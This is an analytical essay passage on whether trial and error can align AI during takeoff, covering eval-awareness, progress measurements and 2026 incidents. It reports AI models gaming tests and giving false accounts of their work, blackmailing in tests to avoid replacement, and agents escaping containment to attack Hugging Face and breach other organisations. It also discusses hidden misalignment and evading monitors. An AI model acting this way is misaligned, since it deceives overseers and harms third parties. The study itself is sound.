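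It is also hard to be sure that iteration will fail. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) applies Wentworth's reasons for failure to an imagined AI comparable to a thousand very clever people thinking fast. Its developers have trained it to accept correction, they can read its thoughts, and many specialists are looking for problems. The essay's guesses for the chance of doom are 25% from a capability jump, 50% from deception or problem-hiding, and 70% from confusion about the goal. Multiplying the chances of escaping each gives about an 11% chance of escaping all three. The essay calls the project reckless and claims only that nobody can know it is doomed. The 11% may be too low even if these guesses are right, because multiplying treats the dangers as independent. If the worlds that escape one danger tend to escape the others, the chance could be as high as 30%.

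A commenter on that essay objects that training on behaviour puts no direct pressure on the thinking behind it. An AI rewarded for searching its own mind for faults might instead learn to write convincing accounts of such searches. The essay's author compares the AI to an algebra student, for whom passing each harder test is at least some evidence of understanding. The commenter replies that people who use an easy measurement as evidence about something hard to measure are usually not measuring what they think, and would do better to ignore it. That seems too strong as a general rule, but it is a serious worry when the AI can recognise a test and guess what its evaluators want.

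### Can researchers still see the failures?

AI models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI evaluator Apollo Research, says this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) says Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

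A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) illustrates the effect on measurement. peralice gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The older model, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%.

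The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. On a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely that peralice wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. When the automatic grader flagged a run, the model's account of its solution made the grader seem wrong. The account proved false on closer inspection, so a less careful tester would have recorded those failures as successes.

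Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test with the same models in similar real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its guess about the test's purpose did. A model succeeded in 61% of runs where it correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but in 23% of runs where it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

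The test cases only roughly match real ones, and six models are a small sample. Still, the result doesn't fit the fear that models behave well only when watched. It suggests that developers could also waste a round of trial and error by fixing a fault that exists mainly in the test.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes two further methods: monitoring models during training and use, and adversarial audits that search for failures. According to Infobae, the audits caught models using credentials that were not theirs and fabricating records, so researchers can still find serious faults when they look hard. But OpenAI says that each generation of models detects tests more easily, and that a test environment realistic enough for one generation may look artificial to the next.

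Another way to check a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding rests largely on exercises in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, so it is not evidence that Astra does so of its own accord. Astra also did better than Sol on OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But better behaviour and poorer visibility would both reduce the number of flags, and the number alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that Astra's design set an alarming precedent, because other companies might extend it until people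 can't follow a model's reasoning at all.

If visibility declines with each generation, a long takeoff loses much of its advantage. In an extreme case, researchers see every problem in the first round, and the chance of seeing a problem, *d*, then halves each round. If they have a 20% chance of fixing a problem they see (*q* = 0.2), their overall chance of a fix is 28% after two rounds and 35% after twelve. Further rounds add almost nothing.

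### Have the hard problems appeared yet?

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, accepts that most current models are pretty well aligned. He argues that this is weak evidence about the future because the hard problems have not yet appeared. People can still understand what a model is doing by reviewing its work, so they have not had to oversee anything smarter than themselves. Models have sometimes turned out to be misaligned, but in ways that were easy to detect, such as stating their bad reasons openly or misbehaving in scenarios that researchers had made up.

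Hubinger still worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Such tasks reward a model for gathering resources and influence, and enough of this training might produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. That agent would have a reason to appear aligned until after its release. In early 2024, he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20–25%, and he says developers have not yet done enough of this training to find out. Experience has mainly taught him about a danger he already considered less likely, which is that learning to predict text will by itself make a model misaligned. He has lowered his estimate of that risk from 5–10% to 1–5%.

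The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same years. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that he quit his job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that people can fail at alignment many times, still be OK and learn from their mistakes. He thinks no new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage, because new models need a lot of capital, improve relatively slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly. He writes in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that he is fairly but not fully convinced of the broader view.

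Some of the best evidence for his side comes from Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved*. Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, was nervous in early 2025 because new models were cheating on coding tests and lying, and most would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. Anthropic responded with some extra training data and prompts, and he reports that blackmail in these scenarios fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. His team also removed a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and the model became less aware and better aligned. If test awareness had been keeping its alignment scores up, removing the data should have lowered them.

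This is good evidence that trial and error works on visible faults. But a list of fixed faults contains only faults that somebody noticed, and it would look the same if others had gone unseen. So Garriga-Alonso can't infer from it that failures will stay visible, and Hubinger can't infer that every misalignment so far was easy to detect. Leike says researchers are working "on easy mode" while they can read and understand what models produce. He expects that the work will later feel more like trying to improve a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust.

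Hubinger agrees with Garriga-Alonso that a single new model probably couldn't take over the world. He fears that a misaligned model helping to design its successor will sabotage safety research and align the successor to itself. The decisive failure would then happen in a seemingly ordinary round of model development, before any AI could take power, and people wouldn't learn from it because they wouldn't notice it. Garriga-Alonso hopes that each aligned model will help align a slightly smarter one. Hubinger calls this the main plan and thinks it has a reasonable chance of working, but says Anthropic still relies extensively on human review to catch problems.

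Researchers can prepare by practising on *model organisms*, AI models they deliberately make misaligned to study. Because they planted the fault, they can tell whether a fix has removed it, so *d* is close to 1. But a fix for an artificial fault may not work on a natural one. Hubinger still suspects that such tests will provide the strongest evidence for future training methods, because developers may eventually have to rely on a method without being able to check the result. He also favors interpretability, reasoning that a more capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test, but not clearly better at doing so without thinking about it.

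## How fast and how smooth is AI progress now?

How many rounds of trial and error researchers get depends on how fast AI is improving. The most widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and works out how long a skilled person would take to do each one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

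### Three doubling times

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but published doubling times range from three to seven months. Much of the difference comes from the year in which the trend line starts. METR's original 2025 estimate was about seven months, based on models going back to 2019. Its January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), gives 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks also matters, as the old task set gives 109 days since 2024 instead of 89.

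Extrapolating from a doubling time of 89 days assumes that whatever sped up progress in 2024 will last. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) argued early in the year that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The reasoning seems to be that developers can multiply a small budget much faster than a large one.

The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's January figures, GPT-4o has a horizon of about 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months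 later, has one of 60 minutes. The horizon doubled about every 2.8 months between the two releases, but mostly in the easier range below 30 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out another nine months later with a horizon of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 3.7 months on the harder part of the scale. METR's error range for that model is 170 to 729 minutes, which is consistent with doubling times from two and a half to six months. Four months seems a sensible middle estimate, but it could easily be wrong.

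### From two days' work to a month's

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of the tasks are hard enough for the best models. Only 31 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) adds that errors in the task lengths may have inflated the best models' horizons. One correction would cut them by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

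Suppose, all the same, that a model has a horizon of 16 hours, and ask when one will reach 167 hours, about a working month. The number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{16}\right) \approx 3.4$$

To convert this to rounds of trial and error, one also needs the time between models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November, when thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reviewed it. Taking three months per generation, and the earlier assumption that each round has a 20% chance of producing a working fix, gives:

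| Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon | Model generations | Chance of a working fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 3 | 49% |
| Four months | 13.5 months | 4 | 59% |
| Seven months | 24 months | 8 | 83% |

An error in the doubling time matters more here than an error in the starting horizon. If the true starting horizon is 30% lower, the wait grows by half a doubling time, which is six weeks at the fastest rate and three and a half months at the slowest.

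Generations may be shorter inside the companies. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026, roughly one every six weeks. That would about double the number of generations in the table. But training models this often leaves a company less time to diagnose what went wrong with each. A criticism in the review of GPT-6.2 Astra is that the model optimizes for whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even where the user wanted something else. This fault is old and well known, so a new generation evidently doesn't guarantee a fix.

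All of this assumes that progress continues without long pauses and that a one-month horizon is a useful milestone. The start of takeoff and the first critical try could each come before or after that milestone.

### Benchmark tasks and real research

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. Horizons can be far shorter on other kinds of tasks. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

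METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that results are weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This pattern is worrying for alignment because deciding whether a safety argument holds up is more like those tasks than like fixing a program.

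Ramez Naam criticizes the trend lines in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing them with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. Real work is messier than the tasks behind those lines, and models manage much shorter tasks in it. He also argues that the gap is growing. From June to October, the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that models could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

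Naam is clearly right about the level. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded in October at an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably under four hours, compared with 16 or more on METR's tasks. Naam's point about growth is less certain. The agents' success rate was 23% on the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% on tasks twice as long by October. At those lower success rates, the length of task that agents could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's slowest trend.

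Both comparisons are imperfect. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The success rates understate progress if staff started giving agents harder work, and overstate it if staff learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

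### A steady climb and a sudden one

Whether AI progress looks smooth depends heavily on the measure. Progress has been fast but fairly regular on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. According to iXBT, Epoch puts the growth of the best score at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

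ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI score was 0.5% in March 2026, about 30% in July and 62.7% in September. Someone who tested a model in March would have concluded that AI couldn't solve these puzzles, but within six months it mostly could.

Part of the difference is arithmetic. A success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so steady improvement in the underlying skill produces a long flat stretch, a steep rise and another flat stretch. The odds of success, meaning successes per failure, have no upper limit. If we treat the ARC-AGI-3 scores as success rates, the odds were about 0.005 in March, 0.43 in July and 1.68 in September. They rose about threefold a month in the roughly four months to 24 July (about 85-fold in total) and a little under threefold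 a month in the six weeks to 3 September (almost fourfold in total). So the scores that look like a leap in percentages are much closer to steady exponential growth in odds.

Three scores from different models can't establish a law, and there is no reason to treat odds as the "true" scale. The Epoch index has the opposite bias because it averages over many benchmarks. A jump in one skill barely moves it, so the index can rise steadily while a dangerous capability improves suddenly. A one-point rise also doesn't correspond to any fixed change in what a model can do to people.

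Learning by trial and error is easier if researchers see a model with a partial version of a capability before they see one with the full version, and DeepMind's plan depends on this. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 narrowly met this condition, because an intermediate model scored 30%. But the warning lasted less than two months, so only people who could learn quickly had time to learn from it. These results don't measure how well alignment fixes carried over from one of those models to the next.

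### Is AI research feeding on itself?

If AI does a growing share of AI research, past trends may be a poor guide to future progress. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as depending on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI speeds up progress by doing more research, but each further improvement is harder to find, which slows progress down.

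A simple version imagines that AI does all the research and that only software improves. Each doubling of software quality then doubles the research effort available for the next one. If the next doubling needs *k* times as much work as the last, the time it takes is

$$T_{\text{next}} = \frac{k}{2}\,T_{\text{last}}$$

Progress accelerates if *k* is below 2 and slows if it is above 2. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, take 27 months with *k* = 1.6 and 13 years with *k* = 2.4. Forethought, a research organisation that published similar models in 2025, calls the accelerating case a *software intelligence explosion*, because it could happen without more chips.

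Nobody knows *k*, and the simple model leaves out almost everything that could interfere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by nine economists, breaks the feedback into separate effects so that researchers can estimate each. In a note on the paper published by METR (2026), two of the nine say that the most uncertain effect is the extent to which more capable models speed up algorithmic progress. An acceleration might fade for lack of data, for lack of computing power for training and experiments, or because models become good at research without becoming much better at other things. The two economists don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but they call their parameter estimates very loose.

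Partial automation can speed up research only so much. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, which is useful even if it reaches only the low branches. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people took as long as before to do the other half, research would go only twice as fast. A further speedup would require AI that can do some of the remaining work, just as the robot would have to be taller to reach higher branches.

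The best direct evidence dates from November 2026. Anthropic let METR spend 11 weeks examining its internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it doesn't put much weight on this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

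METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It gave little weight to staff reports of being up to 12 times as fast with the newest model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was because people answered with little effort and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace.

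Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The remaining public evidence is open to dispute. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, by a different method. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports his argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would be expected to bring a one-off jump, and that the rest of the line is less steep once the jump is accounted for.

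Ord's reading shows how speed and continuity get confused. The same few scores can fit either one large step followed by modest growth or a lasting change of pace. The difference matters because a faster pace shortens every later round, while a step happens only once. Scores for the unreleased models kept rising quickly after Mythos, which favours a change of pace. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. That may be true, but readers would have to trust evidence they can't see. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year, compared with Epoch's 14, suggests a speed-up of under 20% at OpenAI, so a doubling at Anthropic needn't mean a doubling across the industry.

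Anthropic's earlier reassurance that the pace of AI progress had not doubled is out of date. The company had set itself a threshold at the point where AI makes it possible to achieve two years of progress in one. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR got 1.97 from the company's private figures, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that by late November Anthropic had stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed its own threshold, judging partly by what it expects from its next models.

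Even a doubled pace falls short of an explosion. METR heard that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and does not yet replace them. In response to the report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Halving the waiting times in the table would count some of the acceleration twice, because doubling times measured up to 2026 already include part of it. But if progress sped up further and the doubling time fell from four months to two after half a year, a one-month horizon would arrive in about 10 months instead of 13.5.

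### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Forecasters looking at roughly the same evidence differ by decades. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of past forecasts) at 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, early 2027 brings the same speedup in AI research that METR reports now, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others is much nearer the early end, mentioning tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

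Some of the gap comes from definitions. The Institute's panel considered AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could automate most AI research well before it met that standard. The panel also answered before METR's November report, which changed the views of several people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a much smaller speed-up in 2026, said the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within the next year.

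The panel's 2050 date is a timeline, and someone could accept it and still expect takeoff to last a week. *AI 2027* gives both a date for the acceleration, which is a timeline, and an interval of less than a year between that and superintelligence, which is close to a takeoff forecast. If METR is right, the acceleration came a few months earlier than *AI 2027* forecast, but this doesn't show that the rest of the scenario will happen on schedule.

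Greenblatt and Shlegeris are forecasting when takeoff ends, which depends on both when it starts and how long it lasts. If superintelligence arrives in two years, a two-year takeoff may have already begun, or there may be twenty more months of fairly ordinary progress followed by a four-month takeoff. Researchers would get six times as many rounds of trial and error during takeoff in the first case, although the date of superintelligence is the same.

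## Do warning shots lead to correction and buy time?

A warning shot is in effect an unplanned round of trial and error. It's only useful if it leads to a lasting correction. For that, the failure has to happen while people can still respond to it. Somebody has to notice it, work out which system was responsible and understand why that system behaved as it did. The developers then have to change something, and the change has to hold for later models too.

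If each of the five steps after the failure has an 80% chance of going right, multiplying those chances gives about a 33% chance that all five do. If each step takes two weeks, the correction takes ten weeks, most of the roughly three months between recent model releases. The 33% is probably too low for a careful company, because a company that monitors its models well is likely to be better at the other steps too. Repeated failures also give people more chances to learn.

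### Would people heed a warning?

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) bases his doubts on COVID-19, which he treats as a warning shot for worse biological disasters. He argues that the world's response fell far short of what managing such risks would take. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It) adds that biosecurity experts had worried about lax laboratories for years before COVID, and that dangerous pathogens leaked fairly regularly despite the rules. It says that even after a large and more or less unambiguous warning from AI, a minimal response, or one that backfires, would be unsurprising.

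People may also disagree about whether a warning has occurred. A comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the essayist Gwern on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which alarmed many users in 2023. Gwern argues that "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw from an event, and that others can see the same event as a minor, easily patched bug.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists four properties that a useful warning needs. It has to come early enough, make a strong impression, happen over a short period and be at least partly unexpected. A slow takeoff makes an early warning more likely, but it may also make the warning more drawn out and less surprising. If AI systems misbehave a little more each month, people may get used to it, and no single incident will seem like news.

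Even if everyone takes a warning seriously, they can learn the wrong lesson from it. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that warnings make the case for AI safety much easier to see, since people can respond to a demonstrated failure instead of a predicted one, but that they won't necessarily draw the right conclusions.

More hopeful writers reply that COVID is only one case. A commenter under *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* says a society's response depends on factors such as whether the danger could affect decision-makers personally, how suddenly the harm arrives and whether workable options already exist. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch spurred American institutions to act. It also describes how its author changed their diet after a routine blood test, though they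 already knew the risks of their eating habits.

A warning could help even if governments do not act. Another commenter on Soares's post imagines one that persuades the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily, perhaps giving safety researchers a couple more years. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect* gives a reason to expect some response from industry. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in weaker commercial systems, and companies work on them because they want their products to behave as intended.

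Soares's argument is mainly about governments, and these replies are mostly about companies, so both could be right. Events in 2026 provide some evidence about each.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The fullest public timeline comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI in November. No court has tested his allegations.

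According to Bonta, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June because agents were looking for weaknesses in their environment. OpenAI took this to be part of the test and let it continue. It repaired the system after an outage on 4 July and resumed testing three days later. The agents had internet access again by 9 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack over the following week.

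Hugging Face detected the intrusion in mid-July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own AI was responsible, which was fairly quick, about a week after the detection according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But if Bonta is right about the alert, OpenAI had seen a sign of trouble 24 days before the announcement and misread it. Such a misreading is close to what Gwern predicted. An agent that searches for weaknesses during a test of its hacking skills looks like it is doing what the testers asked.

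People still disagree about what caused the attack. OpenAI attributes it to an unusual combination of test conditions, a very persistent model and interactions between agents, according to Inc. Russia's (2026) summary of its report. Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, emphasises the agents themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, with agents sacrificing themselves for the group, and argues that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe.

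Whether the year's attacks came from uncontrollable technology or from ordinary negligence matters a great deal for how to fix the problem. Alberto calls the distinction irrelevant in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and that may be true of whether the attacks should worry people. But a company that blames negligence will build stronger barriers around its agents. Those barriers could prevent the next attack without changing what the agents try to do, and the next model might be better at getting past them.

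On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

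The new monitoring aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If an alert suggests a serious breach and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The pause rule might not have helped in June, though, because the people who saw the alert then thought they had an innocent explanation for it.

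On 20 September, 33 days after the announcement, an agent gained limited internet access during a training run. OpenAI contained the incident, and five days later it announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the company used the break to strengthen its defences and had teams of AI agents try to get out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

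September's failure was much smaller than July's, and the company reacted faster. But it was the second containment failure within ten weeks, so the first set of fixes had not fully worked. The second set of fixes is hard to judge from outside. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses from their pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

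The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of learning, because OpenAI acted before the public had the model. It halted the release in late September after its own researchers found in internal tests that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, and raised concerns. But the tests also showed that a newer model still had a problem much like July's two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November, so the shelving doesn't seem to have delayed the series for long.

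### Warnings that arrived late

The attack on Hugging Face was unusually easy to detect because the victim noticed it. Other failures came to light much more slowly. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it for 84 days. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, the earliest in April. Its staff discovered this by reviewing 141,000 test runs. KTVU reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May, and that Google disclosed this in September, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

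Sometimes nobody can say for certain whose AI system caused an incident. On 28 September the AI evaluator Transluce reported that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those OpenAI's agents used at around the same time, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

We can judge how much these delays matter by comparing them with the growth in METR's time horizons, which double every four months on the middle estimate.

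| From | To | Delay | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face detects the attack | OpenAI says its AI was responsible | about a week | 4% |
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June (alleged) | The same announcement | 24 days | 15% |
| Access to the Medicare portal | Australian government hears of it | 84 days | 61% |
| First Anthropic incident, April | Public disclosure | 3 to 4 months | 70–100% |
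| Gemini's intrusions, May | Public disclosure | about 4 months | about 100% |

The rows measure different things, and a company may have known about an incident well before it told anybody. Time horizons measure skill at software tasks, which is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Still, the differences are large. A week is a small part of a model generation, so what people learn can influence the next model. In 84 days, a company training a new model every six weeks, as Anthropic recently did, finishes two more, so it may have replaced the model that caused a failure before outsiders can respond.

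Investigating one conspicuous incident can uncover others that had gone unnoticed. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under a new disclosure framework in September. A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of them critical, yet it had taken months to discover and disclose them.

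Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. According to Infobae, he alleges that the company had made only 27 of these cases public. OpenAI replies that it has investigated thoroughly and openly, and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found. Both sides could be right about the facts. The companies have disclosed far more than the sceptics' view would suggest, but if Bonta's numbers are correct, outsiders were still learning from only about a third of OpenAI's failures.

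### When visible difficulty buys time

AI companies partly decide how fast takeoff happens, and their decisions depend on what goes wrong. When OpenAI paused some frontier training in August, its chief executive Sam Altman said that capabilities had accelerated significantly. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* adds that he tied the pause to a commitment to step in when capabilities begin to outpace the company's ability to keep its models safe. The company also cited the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

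If failures prompt delays, the difficulty of alignment affects how much time is available. Suppose three worlds are equally likely, and takeoff lasts 24 months in each unless people slow it down. In the easy world, alignment takes 12 months of research. In the other two it takes 30 months, with visible failures in one and hidden failures in the other.

| World | Research needed | Time if nobody reacts | Time if visible failures add 12 months |
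|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Hard, visible | 30 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Hard, hidden | 30 months | 24 months | 24 months |

If nobody reacts, researchers finish in time only in the easy world, so their chance is one in three. If visible failures give them another year, they also finish in the second world, and their chance doubles to two in three. But a reaction that adds only three months would leave them with 27 months for 30 months of work, so their chance would still be one in three.

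Visible difficulty therefore increases both the labour needed and the labour available, while hidden difficulty increases only the labour needed. Hidden difficulty might even reduce the time available, because a company that keeps finding no problems in its safety tests has a reason to speed up.

The link is weaker than the example implies, because people react to how alarming a failure looks. The attack on Hugging Face was partly a failure of ordinary security, and companies could tighten security without learning much about alignment. A subtle fault that showed up only as a slightly odd test result might take years of research to fix but prompt no delay. So companies may slow down for the wrong problems, though a pause over a security failure can still give researchers time to work on alignment.

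Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 fits the idea that visible failures buy time. In February the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. On 31 August it disclosed that, after the summer's incidents, it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it delayed the initial training of its next model, although no pledge required it to.

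But Anthropic delayed in November because it wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model before going further, not in direct response to a failure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. The September essay gives both the attack on Hugging Face and the recent acceleration of AI progress as reasons for slowing down, so we can't tell how much Anthropic would have done if only one of them had happened.

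Amodei nonetheless takes the attack seriously as a warning. He accepts that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He also asks every leading company to act as if the attack had happened to it. If they do, a failure at one company could give all of them more time.

### How long a delay can companies afford?

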